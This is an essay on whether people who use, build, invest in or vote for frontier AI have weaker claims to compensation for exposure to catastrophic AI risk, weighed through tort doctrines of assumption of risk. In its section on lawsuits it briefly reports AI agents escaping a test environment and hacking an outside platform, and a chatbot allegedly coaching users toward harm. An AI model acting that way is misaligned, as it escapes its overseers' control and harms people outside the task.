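# Do AI users, employees, investors and voters have weaker claims to compensation for catastrophic AI risk?

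## The claim at issue and the people who might lose part of it

The claim at issue is that frontier AI developers owe compensation for catastrophic risk to the people whose lives they endanger, even if nobody is ever harmed. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The danger ranges from large cyberattacks and engineered diseases to human extinction, and the people who run these companies talk about it openly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to an Associated Press report that Boston 25 News carried.

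An exposure claim is a claim to compensation for having faced a risk, whether or not the harm occurs. If such claims exist at all, billions of people hold one. Some of these people, the participants, pay for frontier AI products, work for the developers, own shares in them or vote for politicians who want faster AI development. Non-participants face the same risk but do none of these things. The question is whether participants should therefore get less compensation, or none. Philosophers and lawyers have written little about this directly, so most of the useful arguments come from older disputes about injury, risk and shared wrongdoing.

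### Why exposure might ground a claim

Under the law and in common sense, people usually owe compensation only after they injure someone. A driver who speeds past a pedestrian and misses him may get a fine, but he owes the pedestrian nothing. That seems tolerable partly because, if the driver had hit him, the pedestrian or his family could have sued, and the driver or his insurer would have paid. If nobody could ever collect compensation, even after a collision, the pedestrian would bear a risk for the driver's convenience and get nothing for it in any outcome. It would then be much harder to say that the driver owes him nothing for the near miss.

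Nobody could collect compensation after extinction, because there would be no claimants, heirs or courts, and no companies to pay. Payment may also be impossible after a much smaller catastrophe. In *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, Athrappully (2026) reports that Anthropic warned the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. Athrappully takes this from a lawsuit that cites the filing, so the wording may not be Anthropic's own. Developers therefore have to pay whatever they owe for this kind of risk before the catastrophe happens.

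A developer could pay before the outcome is known, or promise to pay if AI turns out well. The promised payment has to be slightly larger, because the claimant collects only if he survives. If *p* is the probability of death and *V* is the money value of a life, someone who wants *pV* for bearing the risk needs a promise of *pV*/(1 − *p*). At a risk of 1%, the promised payment is only about 1% larger, which hardly matters. A more serious problem is that the claimant gets nothing if AI neither kills anyone nor makes much money, even though he bore the risk in that case too.

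Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue for compensation on grounds of fairness. They observe that creating machine superintelligence, AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive abilities, would expose every human to some risk of extinction, "whether or not they participate in or consent to the project". Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Because she shares the risk, they argue, fairness requires that she also receive a commensurate portion of the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by someone else's activity, especially where full payment after the harm is impossible because the victim is dead or the perpetrator lacks money or insurance.

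The argument binds only those who already give fairness some weight. In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues also warn against applying the principle so strictly that it discourages useful risk-taking. They note that charging innovators for the dangers they create, without crediting them for the benefits they spread, could produce worse incentives than doing neither. A developer might use that warning to argue that cheap medicine and free software are already the girl's share. Her case is also the easy one. The argument covers everyone the project puts at risk, including the engineers and shareholders, but it does not by itself settle whether a "commensurate" portion for them is as large as hers.

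There are two answers to the objection that someone who faced a risk and survived has lost nothing. The first is that people pay to avoid small chances of death, for instance when they buy a safer car, so a person who bears such a chance for someone else's profit has given up something of value. The second doesn't rely on loss and treats the girl as an involuntary investor. Her life was at stake in the venture and nobody asked her, so she should get a return if it makes a profit. The size of the claim depends on the risk under both answers, but under the second it also depends on the profits.

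*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) already proposes a way to share those profits, though on other grounds. It suggests that AI firms voluntarily sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if these ever reach a historically unprecedented level, with 1% of the world's total economic output as an indicative threshold. Such profits, which transformative AI might bring its developers, are the obvious source of money for exposure claims, and Dafoe and Flynn worked on both texts. But the main reasons the paper gives for the clause are job loss and extreme inequality. It aims to help people who become unemployed through no fault of their own, and it notes that voters of all political colours are more willing to support such people. The proposal therefore already includes the idea that fault affects what a person should get, but it doesn't treat the money as compensation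 for a risk of death, and a person could qualify for help without anyone asking what dangers he had faced.

### What a claim might be worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) shows how to put a dollar value on exposure to risk. Jones starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US government agencies routinely use when they set safety policy. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to an average American. That is more than the country's annual output per person, which is around $85,000. But the $100,000 reflects the value of all the remaining years of a life, perhaps forty or more, while output per person measures a single year.

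Jones asks how much to spend on preventing the catastrophe. If each of 8 billion people were owed his figure of $100,000, the total would be $800 trillion, about ten times world output in 2017, which Bostrom and colleagues put at $81 trillion. A firm that had just reached the Windfall Clause threshold that year would have earned about $0.8 trillion. At that level, it would need nearly a thousand years of profits to pay everyone.

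Both inputs are uncertain. The 1% is an assumption, which Jones calls a reasonable benchmark for the next two decades, and his model lets the risk vary between 0% and 2%. He also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. At 5%, the same method yields $500,000 per person.

The $10 million is an American value. Scaling it down to average world income would cut the typical claim to something like $13,000 and the total to roughly $100 trillion, still more than a year of world output. It would also give a villager in a poor country a fraction of what a Californian gets for the same risk of death, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that began from fairness to a girl in Azerbaijan. Jones measures what people would pay to escape a risk, but compensation seems to call for the amount they would demand for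 bearing it. That amount could well be higher, since what people will pay is limited by what they own. So $100,000 per person is an illustration, useful mainly because it gives everyone the same starting claim.

Even after all these adjustments, the claims add up to more than any plausible fund, so the claimants compete. Suppose a fund of $1 trillion is split equally among 8 billion people. Each gets $125. Now suppose 2 billion of them are participants and a rule halves their claims. If the fund divides its money in proportion to the remaining claims, each participant gets about $71 and each non-participant about $143. The numbers are invented, but they show that every deduction from one person's claim increases what others receive.

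Who gains from weakening a claim depends on how compensation is paid. If it comes from a fixed fund, the other claimants get more. If a developer pays claim by claim, the developer keeps whatever it does not have to pay out. These two outcomes need separate defences, because someone might accept that the villager should come before the shareholder and still see no reason why the company that created the risk should profit from the shareholder's weaker claim.

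Competition between claimants would mostly disappear if AI made the world rich enough. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a world economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, where 5% of output would give every human $40,000 a year. That would cover a $100,000 claim in two and a half years, and few people would care much who was paid first. The ranking of claims matters most if AI makes its owners very rich but world output grows less than fiftyfold.

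### Five claimants

Five imagined people make the question easier to handle. Each begins with an exposure claim of $100,000.

The subscriber pays every month for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and uses it for work emails and recipes. The researcher trains models at a frontier developer, earns a high salary and knows the arguments about catastrophe better than almost anyone. The saver has a pension fund that holds shares in AI companies, though she may never have noticed. The voter backed a pro-AI candidate, perhaps because of AI or because of taxes. The farmer is the non-participant. He does none of these things, and of the five, his position is most like that of the girl in Azerbaijan.

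Giving them equal claims assumes that they face equal risks and that their lives count equally. This is roughly true for extinction but less so for smaller disasters. An engineered disease might reach a remote farm late or never, and an attack on the banking system would hurt the saver more than a goat herder. Starting with equal claims also ignores age, although a 25-year-old has more years to lose than a pensioner. These differences would matter to anyone running a real fund, but the example leaves them out because they have nothing to do with participation.

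Many people belong to several of these groups. The researcher very likely uses her employer's product, may well own its stock, and votes. A schoolteacher can subscribe to a chatbot, save through a pension fund that owns the big technology companies, and vote for a candidate who likes them. This overlap is a problem for any rule that subtracts a set amount for each kind of participation. Four deductions of $25,000 would wipe out a $100,000 claim, although none of the four might look severe alone. People who belong to none of the groups could also be rather rare in rich countries, in which case a rule that favours them would move money mostly towards poor countries. Some people will count that in the rule's favour, but that reason is separate from anything the participants did.

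### Four reasons to reduce a claim

People who think participants should get less compensation tend to argue all at once that participants knew about the risk, agreed to it, helped create it and profited from it. Knowledge, consent, responsibility and payment are separate reasons, and each would reduce a claim in a different way.

Knowledge means only that a person was aware of the danger, and by itself it does little to weaken a claim. The warnings have been public for years. CBS News, in *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". A farmer who watches the news knows this as well as someone who subscribes to an AI service, and he has not agreed to anything. If knowledge alone reduced claims, a developer could reduce the compensation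 it owes by issuing more frightening warnings.

Consent requires a choice to accept the danger. The corresponding legal defence is assumption of risk, which bars a person from recovering compensation for a risk they knowingly and voluntarily accepted. Real consent removes the whole claim for the accepted risk, rather than a percentage of it, but does not affect claims for other risks. Consenting does not imply blame, since a volunteer in a drug trial consents to a risk and does nothing wrong.

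Responsibility concerns the danger a person helps create for others, so it does not depend on whether she consented to her own death. The researcher might dread the outcome and accept none of the risk to herself, but still have made the farmer's death more likely. A deduction for responsibility would presumably vary with the size of the person's contribution, which could be very small for one subscriber among millions.

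Payment already received is a separate reason to reduce a claim. A salary, a rise in share prices or a useful product may have covered part of what the person was owed, and that part is deducted dollar for dollar. This applies even if the recipient did not consent or do anything wrong. Someone who inherits AI shares from an aunt has received money whatever he thinks of AI. It is hard to decide which benefits count, because an employer who pays someone to write code has not obviously paid her for a chance of extinction, and the farmer may also get cheaper medicine from the same technology.

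The researcher might lose part of the claim on all four grounds, while the saver who never reads her pension statement might lose part of it only on the last. A blanket rule that participants get less compensation would treat the two alike.

### Where the law stands

No scheme appears to pay anyone for exposure to AI risk, and the 2026 lawsuits closest to the subject seek other remedies. On 12 November four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued five developers in a San Francisco court: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI business of SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. As Athrappully describes it, the injunction would bar each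 company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model.

The nonprofits argue that the companies break California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. They point to an incident in July 2026 when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped a test environment and hacked into an outside platform. The nonprofits claim a more modest injury for themselves. According to Boston 25 News, they say the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other planned work. A court would not have to compare the subscriber with the farmer to decide their suit, because an order to stop would protect both.

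States have also sued. Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked the judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, and they seek financial penalties and limits on self-improving models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the July attack, seeks the remedies in its title. Civil penalties punish a company for breaking the law but do not compensate each person it exposed to a risk.

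## The view that taking part is consent

Consent could weaken a participant's claim more than knowledge, responsibility or past payment could, because it could remove the claim altogether. A climber who falls off a cliff has less to complain about than the walker he lands on, because the climber chose the danger. On the view that taking part is consent, the subscriber, the researcher, the saver and the voter have no complaint about the risk, or a smaller one than the farmer has, because they joined in after years of public warnings and he stayed out.

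Two examples from the legal scholar Avihay Dorfman resemble the voter and the saver. *Assumption of Risk, After All* (Dorfman, 2014) argues that a citizen who votes for a talented but unreliable politician cannot complain about the immigration policy that follows, and that sophisticated investors cannot complain when their portfolios collapse. In his view, these people are harmed but nobody wrongs them, because the harm came through their own free choices. Dorfman was not writing about AI, and an unwelcome policy or a fall in share prices is very different from a chance of death. Still, if the principle is sound, it should apply to some people who take part in AI development.

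### What the legal defence requires

Lawyers call the defence assumption of risk, or *volenti non fit injuria* ("to a willing person no injury is done"). In its traditional form, the injured person must have known about the specific danger, understood how serious it was and accepted it voluntarily. *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* (Simons, 2002) describes how some nineteenth-century judges required less. They rejected claims from people who merely should have known about a danger, and didn't look hard at whether those people had any real choice. Later courts required the claimant to have actually known about the particular risk that the defendant created.

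Knowing about a danger does not by itself amount to consent. Suppose a shop has a wet floor in front of its only exit and a sign warning about it. A customer who reads the sign knows about the danger, but she has to cross the floor to get home, so she hasn't volunteered to take the risk. English lawyers have a second maxim for this, *sciens non est volens*, "knowing is not volunteering". The farmer may know about the danger from AI too, but participants also did something they could have refused to do.

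It is less clear what counts as appreciating the danger from AI. Nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, but we say that a climber accepted the risk of falling even if he didn't know his exact chance. The researcher, who has followed the arguments for years, probably understands the risk as well as anyone can. A subscriber who once heard that AI might end the world and took it for marketing is a much weaker example of someone who appreciates the danger.

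A person can accept a risk expressly, usually by signing a contract that releases the other side from liability, or by implication. Simons points out that such a contract can cover dangers the signer never thought of, so a gym member who signs a waiver may lose a claim over a hazard she didn't know about. Courts are less willing to enforce these contracts for services such as medical care, or when the defendant acted recklessly. If there is no contract, a court may infer acceptance from what the person did. Any argument that covers all four groups has to rely on their conduct because, although the subscriber has clicked through terms of use, the voter has signed nothing.

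### The Flopper, the horse and the football game

The best-known American case is *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co*, which the Court of Appeals of New York decided in 1929. James Murphy had sued a Coney Island amusement park over the Flopper, a ride with a moving belt that ran uphill between padded walls. Riders tried to stay standing, and many fell. Murphy's party watched for a while before joining in. He fell and broke his kneecap, and a jury found in his favour.

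Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. He wrote that people who take part in a sport accept its dangers so far as these are "obvious and necessary", and that "the timorous may stay at home". In his view, the ride's name was a warning, other visitors were tumbling about in front of Murphy, and there would have been no reason to get on without the chance of a fall.

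He also said the park might have had to pay if the danger had been hidden, if it had been so serious that riders would assume someone had taken precautions, or if accidents had been so common that the ride was too dangerous to continue. The Flopper had about 250,000 visitors a year, and a nurse at the park's emergency hospital knew of no earlier broken bones. However, Murphy said he had landed on bare wood where there should have been padding. Cardozo thought this would have been a hidden defect if true, but the jury had not decided the case on that basis.

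A developer could fairly say that the danger from AI is not hidden, since the heads of AI companies have talked about it in public for years. The limit for serious dangers is a bigger problem for the developer, because a subscriber might reasonably assume that no government would let a company sell her a product if making it could kill everyone. The developer could reply that its warnings should have corrected her, but many customers will take the product being on sale as evidence that the warnings are exaggerated. The danger is also not "necessary" in the way that a fall was necessary to the Flopper, because the chance of falling was why people rode it, while the risk of extinction is no part of why people subscribe to ChatGPT.

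The English case of *Wooldridge v Sumner* (1962) shows how easily consent is confused with the absence of negligence. A horse injured a photographer at a competition, and his claim failed in the Court of Appeal. The judges reasoned that a rider concentrating on a fast event will sometimes misjudge things, so a spectator has a claim only if the rider recklessly disregarded his safety. The photographer lost because the rider had not been negligent, not because he had agreed to be hurt. Lord Justice Diplock added that, without an express contract, the *volenti* (consent) maxim does not apply to ordinary negligence where the duty of care arises only because one person's acts may affect another. If courts took the same approach to AI, a developer might escape liability for honest mistakes, but it could not use people's participation as an excuse for recklessness.

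Thirty years later, California's highest court separated the two ideas in *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), a case about a game of touch football at a Super Bowl party. Kendra Knight told Michael Jewett to play less roughly or she would have to stop. On the next play he knocked her over and stepped on her hand, and surgeons amputated her little finger after three operations failed. The lead opinion distinguished between primary and secondary assumption of risk. In primary assumption of risk, the defendant had no duty to protect the claimant from the danger, so she recovers nothing. In secondary assumption of risk, the defendant broke a duty and the claimant went ahead although she knew of the danger. A jury can then reduce her damages, but her knowledge doesn't eliminate them.

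The opinion illustrates the difference with a ski resort. A resort has no duty to flatten the bumps on a ski run, because they are part of skiing, but it does have a duty to maintain its towropes. A skier can recover damages if a broken towrope injures him, even if he knew that the resort sometimes neglected its towropes. The court upheld judgment for Jewett without a trial, according to Casemine's *Primary Assumption of Risk Affirmed as Complete Defense in Comparative Fault Context*.

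A dissenting judge would have based the defence on implied consent, but the lead opinion called it "thoroughly unrealistic" to say that people who do something dangerous agree to other people's negligence. Drivers know that others on the road can be careless, but they don't excuse that carelessness by driving. Similarly, a subscriber who suspects that AI companies cut corners has not given them permission to do so.

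This distinction suggests a more careful version of the consent view. A participant arguably accepts any danger that would remain if every developer took all reasonable care, just as a skier accepts the bumps, but not the danger added by haste or carelessness. Suppose that the total risk is 1%, of which 0.4 percentage points would remain under reasonable care. The participant would then lose $40,000 of her $100,000 claim. Nobody could measure this split with much confidence, but the principle seems more reasonable than treating participation as acceptance of everything a developer might do.

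### Why many states reduce damages instead

American courts used to have little reason to separate consent from carelessness, because a claimant who had knowingly accepted a risk and one who had been careless about his own safety both recovered nothing. This changed when states adopted comparative fault, which reduces a person's damages by his own share of responsibility. A careless claimant could now recover part of his loss, so it was hard to explain why someone who had noticed the danger, and perhaps handled it sensibly, should still recover nothing.

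Simons illustrates the problem with a rink whose ice is dangerously slippery because the owner prepared it badly. If the old defence survives, a skater who should have noticed the ice but didn't can recover part of his damages, while a skater who noticed it and carried on recovers nothing, even if he was skilled enough for this to be reasonable. The defence is even harder to justify against rescuers. A father who runs into a burning building to save his child knows what he is risking, but few people would want the landlord who caused the fire to escape liability for that reason. Most states therefore brought such cases under comparative fault, as did the American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise American law and recommend improvements to it. Some courts, including those of Georgia, Maryland and Nebraska, still treated assumption of risk as a separate defence when Simons wrote.

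Simons compares four ways of treating someone who knowingly faces a danger that another person's negligence has created.

| Approach | If facing the danger was reasonable | If it was unreasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional defence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Merger into comparative fault | Full damages | Part of the damages |
| Partial merger | Nothing | Part of the damages |
| Comparison in every case | Part of the damages | Part of the damages |

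Merger, the most common approach, counts against the consent view because under it a reasonable choice, such as using a chatbot to write work emails, does not reduce a claimant's compensation. Partial merger has the odd result that people who take a risk sensibly recover less than people who take it foolishly. Its defenders say that sensible risk-takers have often already been paid for the danger, but Simons replies that this is true only of a small group, such as firefighters.

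The moderate form of the consent view is closest to comparison in every case. *Knight* is compatible with it, since the lead opinion allows a jury to consider someone's voluntary choice of an unusually risky sport even if the choice was reasonable. Simons finds it harder to justify percentages for consent than for fault. He has a point, because two people can each be partly to blame for an accident, but it's unclear what consenting 40% would mean. The ski-run version avoids this problem by dividing the risk instead of the consent.

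### People who approach a danger to gain from it

All these cases involve defendants who may have been careless. An exposure claim doesn't depend on carelessness, because the argument from the girl in Azerbaijan applies even to a developer that takes every reasonable precaution. The nearest legal equivalent is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it wasn't negligent. The Restatement (Third) of Torts applies this to activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and remain very dangerous however careful people are. Training frontier models could plausibly meet both conditions, but strict liability compensates only for harm that has happened.

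An exception in Section 24 of the same Restatement comes closer than any other rule here to separating users from bystanders. In the 2005 final draft, quoted by Simons (2009) in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, strict liability does not apply to people who suffer harm because they approached the dangerous animal or activity "for the purpose of securing some benefit". If a tiger escapes from a zoo and mauls a neighbour, the zoo has to pay him even if it took every precaution. A visitor mauled inside the zoo has to prove negligence, because she came to enjoy the animals. Similarly, in some states an airline is strictly liable to people on the ground who are harmed in a crash, but passengers have to prove negligence.

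The subscriber resembles the zoo visitor, and the farmer resembles the neighbour. The researcher resembles a vet in another of the Restatement's examples, who is paid to treat a dangerous dog and so cannot recover under strict liability. By analogy, a careful developer would owe compensation to the farmer but not to the subscriber or the researcher. A careless developer would owe all three, since section 24 does not affect negligence claims. The analogy fits the saver and the voter less well, because owning a share or casting a vote is not much like approaching a dangerous animal.

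This rule helps the consent view a great deal because nobody has to prove that the zoo visitor agreed to anything or thought about tigers escaping. She only has to have come for her own benefit. Likewise, a developer wouldn't have to investigate what each of its customers had read about extinction. The rule rests on the idea that strict liability seems fairest when a few people get the benefits and others bear the danger, and less fair when the injured person also came to benefit.

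Simons notes that everyone benefits a little from blasting, because it makes buildings cheaper, so defining benefit that broadly would leave nobody with a strict liability claim. A developer might similarly argue that the farmer benefits from AI through cheaper medicine. Section 24 blocks this argument, because the farmer never approached AI in order to get the medicine. The developer would also have trouble using the rule against the subscriber, since it covers only harm that people suffer because they came close, and she would presumably die in an extinction whether or not she had ever opened ChatGPT.

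### Why a chosen risk might leave no complaint

The moral case starts from the difference between a chosen gamble and bad luck. One man loses $10,000 at a casino, and his neighbour loses $10,000 when lightning burns down his barn. Most people are more inclined to help the man who lost his barn. The gambler could have walked away, and he would have kept his winnings if he had won. If other people covered his losses, he would be gambling with their money. The saver is in a similar position with her pension, because she keeps the gains if AI shares rise and should not expect strangers to pay if they fall. Showing that she also staked her life requires a further argument.

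Dorfman tries to show that choice matters in itself. He imagines a marathon that the organisers carelessly hold during a heatwave. One runner doesn't notice the heat, and another feels it but fails to think about it. Both collapse, and both can sue, although a court might reduce their damages. A third runner is an Olympic athlete who is inventing a drug to protect people from extreme heat. She knows how dangerous the race is and has good reasons to run. Dorfman argues that she cannot complain about her injuries, even though her decision was sensible. The organisers should treat her as a free and equal person, which includes accepting that the decision was hers to make. A researcher who thinks hard about extinction and decides to build AI anyway seems to be in a similar position to this third runner.

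Critics of the defence reply that agreeing to face a danger is different from agreeing to pay for the consequences. Lord Denning, an English judge, held that the defence requires an agreement to give up the claim itself. Dorfman answers that a duty of care exists because the person it protects has a right to safety, and that someone who knowingly puts up with a breach of the duty gives up that right, which leaves no wrong to sue over.

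I'm not needed to settle this for tort law in general, but Dorfman's answer seems weaker for exposure claims.

A test pilot may accept the danger of a flight and still expect a fee. Similarly, a subscriber could think the risk from AI is worth taking and still want a share of the profits for bearing it. For an exposure claim, the payment is part of what would make the risk acceptable, so her willingness to face the risk doesn't show that she would face it unpaid.

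Dorfman also cites the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) bases assumption of risk on the conditions under which people choose, not on the mere fact that they chose. Those conditions can be better or worse, so the moderate form of the consent view could reduce some claims more than others. It could greatly reduce the claim of a researcher who had good information and several other job offers, but barely reduce the claim of a saver whose employer picked her pension fund, since she chose under poor conditions, if she chose at all.

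Simons thinks the traditional defence was much too broad, but would consider keeping it where the claimant fully preferred the risk. A claimant fully prefers a risk if she favours the wrongful option over the safe one the defendant could have offered. His example is a passenger who urges the driver to speed. A passenger who only puts up with the speeding doesn't qualify, since she would rather the driver slowed down.

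Most subscribers are like the passenger who puts up with it. They would happily take the same chatbot from a company that ran a smaller risk of catastrophe. Their preference is less obvious if safety means delay. A man with a terminal illness might want developers to move as fast as possible because a cure in ten years would come too late for him, and a voter might back a candidate because she promises to scrap safety rules. These people prefer the riskier option, and the consent view is most convincing for them. But they are a minority of participants, and the man with the illness might never have paid for an AI product.

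Simons would also consider the defence for people who insist on a relationship with the person who endangers them, such as a stranded motorist who begs a drunk driver for a lift. If the driver had refused, the motorist would have faced no danger from him. An AI company could close the subscriber's account, but this would not make her any safer.

In a later paper, *Exploring the Relationship between Consent, Assumption of Risk, and Victim Negligence*, Simons (2014) explains why courts accept consent more readily than assumption of risk. In typical consent cases, both sides gain from the interaction, or the defendant justifiably relies on the other person's agreement. A subscription does benefit both sides, but reliance is harder to find, because a developer training its next model is counting on the subscriber's monthly payment and has never asked whether she agrees to the danger.

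### What abstainers gave up

Another argument is that equal compensation is unfair to people who refused to take part. Imagine two equally good engineers. One joins a frontier developer for $400,000 a year. The other turns down the same offer because she thinks the work is too dangerous, and earns $200,000 a year elsewhere. After five years she has given up $1 million. If a fund then pays each of them $100,000 for the same exposure, the engineer who took the job still has the extra $1 million. The one who refused might reasonably feel that the fund has ignored her sacrifice.

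The argument is persuasive for the engineer but weak for the farmer, who may never have had an offer to refuse. It is also weak against ordinary users. If a chatbot is worth $300 a year more to a subscriber than she pays for it, ten years of use leaves her $3,000 better off, which is 3% of her $100,000 claim. The engineer's complaint is about money, so a fund could answer it by deducting part of the other engineer's extra pay from his compensation, without deciding whether he consented to anything.

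### What the five would receive

Under the strict form of the consent view, participants receive no compensation. Simons (2026), in *A New Framework for Understanding Consent in Tort Law*, states the corresponding rule for intentional wrongs such as battery, which is that actual consent removes the wrong and therefore the liability. Under the moderate form, participants receive reduced compensation. The one-half reduction used here is only an illustration.

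| Claimant | What would count as consent | Strict form | Moderate form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | Paying for and using ChatGPT | $0 | $50,000 |
| Researcher | Taking and keeping the job | $0 | $50,000 |
| Saver | Holding AI shares through a pension | $0 | $50,000 |
| Voter | Backing a pro-AI candidate | $0 | $50,000 |
| Farmer | Nothing | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The strict form goes further than the traditional legal defence, which requires that a person knew of the risk and voluntarily accepted it. A court applying that test would not reject the claim of a saver who did not know what her pension fund owned, or of a voter who cared only about taxes. Sergienko (2006), in *Assumption of Risk As a Defense to Negligence*, argues that the defence should not always require conscious consent, and compares it with contract law. That argument might help a developer against a subscriber who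 never read the terms, but it is hard to see how it could help against the saver, who may have made no decision about AI.

Under the strict form, if a $1 trillion fund excluded 2 billion participants, the farmer and the rest of the other 6 billion people would each get about $167, instead of $125 under an equal split. But consent alone doesn't explain why the participants' share should go to the farmer, because when the defense of assumption of risk succeeds in court, the defendant keeps the money.

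## The view that nobody has consented to this risk

The consent view holds only if participants accepted the risk of an AI catastrophe in particular, which is doubtful. They may have accepted only some smaller risk, or known too little about the catastrophic one to accept it. A catastrophe would also kill them whether or not they took part, so it is unclear how taking part could count as accepting the risk. This last objection is the strongest, although a participant could still give up a claim in another way.

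### A bet on a road race

Two South African drivers raced a Fiat and a Vauxhall down a country road with a sharp bend. Each had a passenger, and Vorster, the passenger in the Fiat, had bet ten rand on the race. His driver tried to overtake at the bend, the cars touched, and the Fiat left the road at about 70 miles an hour and overturned. Vorster was severely injured and sued his driver and the Vauxhall's insurer, which argued that he had consented to the danger.

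In *Vorster v Santam Insurance* (1972), the court found that Vorster had accepted the mechanical hazards of the race, which the drivers could not reasonably control, but had not accepted negligent driving. The defence failed because negligence had caused the crash.

A ChatGPT subscriber accepts hazards such as wrong answers, leaked emails and outages. But if a man who bets on a road race has not consented to bad driving, it is hard to see how she has consented to extinction. A catastrophe might well come from a model that OpenAI is still training, or from a rival's model that she has never used.

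Her subscription also continues while the models change. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against setting an acceptable risk for one release and then applying it to every later one. If a 2% chance of extinction is acceptable for one model, by the same reasoning it is acceptable for its successor and for each competitor's model. After 35 such releases, humanity's chance of survival would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, and someone who accepted the risk from one model has not accepted this cumulative risk.

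The scope objection is much weaker for the researcher. She has read about extinction and knows that models like her employer's might cause it, so she can't say that she had some other danger in mind. She can rely on *Vorster* only for harm caused by negligence. She may have accepted the danger that would remain if every developer took reasonable care, which is like the mechanical hazards of the race or the bumps on a ski run.

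Vorster did not recover all his damages either. The court rejected the argument that he had consented, but it held that his part in the race put him "in it" with the two drivers and that he should share the blame equally. Each defendant therefore paid a third, and he bore the remaining third. Similarly, a fund could find that the researcher never consented to a catastrophe and still reduce her claim for her part in bringing it closer.

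### Accepting a risk that nobody can measure

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people can understand the effects of intelligent systems only to a limited extent because those systems are unpredictable. In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he declines to guess how a superintelligence would kill people. He says squirrels planning to kill humans could think of some methods, but never of the ones humans could come up with. If he is right, nobody can tell a subscriber what she would be agreeing to, so she could not give informed consent, and neither could the researcher or the developer's chief executive.

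*AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) raises a similar problem for ordinary products. Some AI systems can change how they operate after a user agrees to the terms, so she cannot know what she is agreeing to.

Experts also disagree about the size of the risk. Fridman says the engineers he talks to put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 1% to 20%, while Yampolskiy puts it above 99.99%. A subscriber's claim would be worth $100,000 at 1% but $2 million at 20%, and she might object strongly to the larger risk even if the smaller one hadn't bothered her. Häggström says there are no reliable risk estimates for the release of a new model, though he judges current risk levels to be well into double digits.

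However, people often accept uncertain risks. The first volunteers to take a new drug can't know all its side effects, because the trial exists partly to find them, and few people think this makes their consent invalid. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that valid consent requires only a minimal understanding of the act. In one of its examples, Daria thinks she is proposing a kiss, but Ezra thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough and says "yes." He hasn't consented to the kiss, because he doesn't know she is proposing one. But he could consent to it without knowing everything about it. By that standard, a participant who understands that AI might kill her, and that nobody knows how likely this is, may understand enough to consent.

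That seems right, and people who make exposure claims have a further reason to accept it. They ask for compensation based on a rough estimate of the risk, so it would be odd for them to say that the risk is too poorly understood for anyone to consent to it. The two cases differ somewhat, because a fund that underestimates the risk can pay more later, while someone who consents on the basis of a bad estimate may lose her whole claim.

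The drug trial has other features that AI development lacks. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* argues that imperfectly informed consent can be valid when institutions protect people's autonomy. In the United States, federal funding for research usually requires a review of the consent procedures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. The Petrie-Flom Center (2023), at Harvard Law School, explains that federal rules give potential subjects the right to make an informed decision about taking part, and that they cannot waive their right to protection. Most importantly, a volunteer can avoid the drug's risks by refusing to take part, while the subscriber would still be exposed to the risks of AI development, like everyone else, if she refused to use ChatGPT.

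### Why cancelling does not help

Assumption of risk presupposes that a person could have avoided the danger by declining to take part. If a flying wheel has a one in a million chance of killing a spectator at a motor race and no chance of killing her at home, she can avoid the whole risk by not going. Cardozo's advice that "the timorous may stay at home" was reasonable because the Flopper, a ride at Coney Island, couldn't hurt anyone who stayed away.

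The subscriber's decision affects only her added risk, which is the risk she faces if she keeps her subscription minus the risk she faces if she cancels. A spectator who stays away faces none of the danger, so the spectator's added risk is the whole risk. The subscriber would face almost as much risk if she canceled, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill former customers too. Santa Clara University's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* (2024) makes the same point about AI in general. It says "We can't escape either" about a doomsday scenario and a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian.

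If people accept only the risk that their own participation adds, the subscriber has accepted almost none. Suppose that the total risk is 1%, that half of it would disappear if AI companies had no customers, and that a billion customers contribute equally to that half. Her subscription then adds 0.5% ÷ 1 billion, or 5 × 10⁻¹², to her chance of death. At $10 million per life, this would reduce her $100,000 claim by $0.00005, or one two-hundredth of a cent.

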